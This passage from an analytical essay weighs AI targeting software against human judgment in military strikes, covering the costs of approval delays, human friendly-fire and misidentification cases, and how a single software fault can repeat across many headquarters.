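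Delay is a bigger problem at a high tempo. One extra minute on each of 1,000 decisions an hour would add nearly 17 hours of work every hour, so a cell of 20 would have to almost double. A crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait even a minute. For a deliberate strike on a building, slower approval is much less of a problem, and people nearby have the most to gain from it. Since all these remedies were tested outside real targeting, a headquarters would have to try them in its own exercises, with false targets and hidden civilian objects placed in the data.

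### How people do without the software

Supporters of targeting software can fairly ask how it compares with people, who also misidentify targets. People bombed refugees' tractors near Djakovica without using such software. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes a mistake he made in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two of his own men.

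Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still objects to letting a machine make the decision in close combat, because he believes it cannot judge intent and context as a soldier can. His own case is weak evidence for that belief, since a soldier's judgment failed, but it supports his view that software can serve as a check. The case also shows that several human sources can agree and still be wrong, so agreement between an analyst and a program deserves no special trust.

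The evidence on average accuracy is mixed. Maven identified fewer objects correctly than human analysts did in the 2024 tests, while the pathology experts performed better with AI than without it. Software might also examine footage that no analyst would have watched. If it finds a school that staff would otherwise have missed, it protects people even if its error rate elsewhere is fairly high.

Average accuracy does not measure how widely a mistake is repeated. An analyst who cannot tell a grain dryer from a radar will make errors in her own target folders until a colleague notices. A program with the same fault will repeat it in every headquarters that uses it, possibly hundreds of times a day, and each reviewer will see only a few of the errors.
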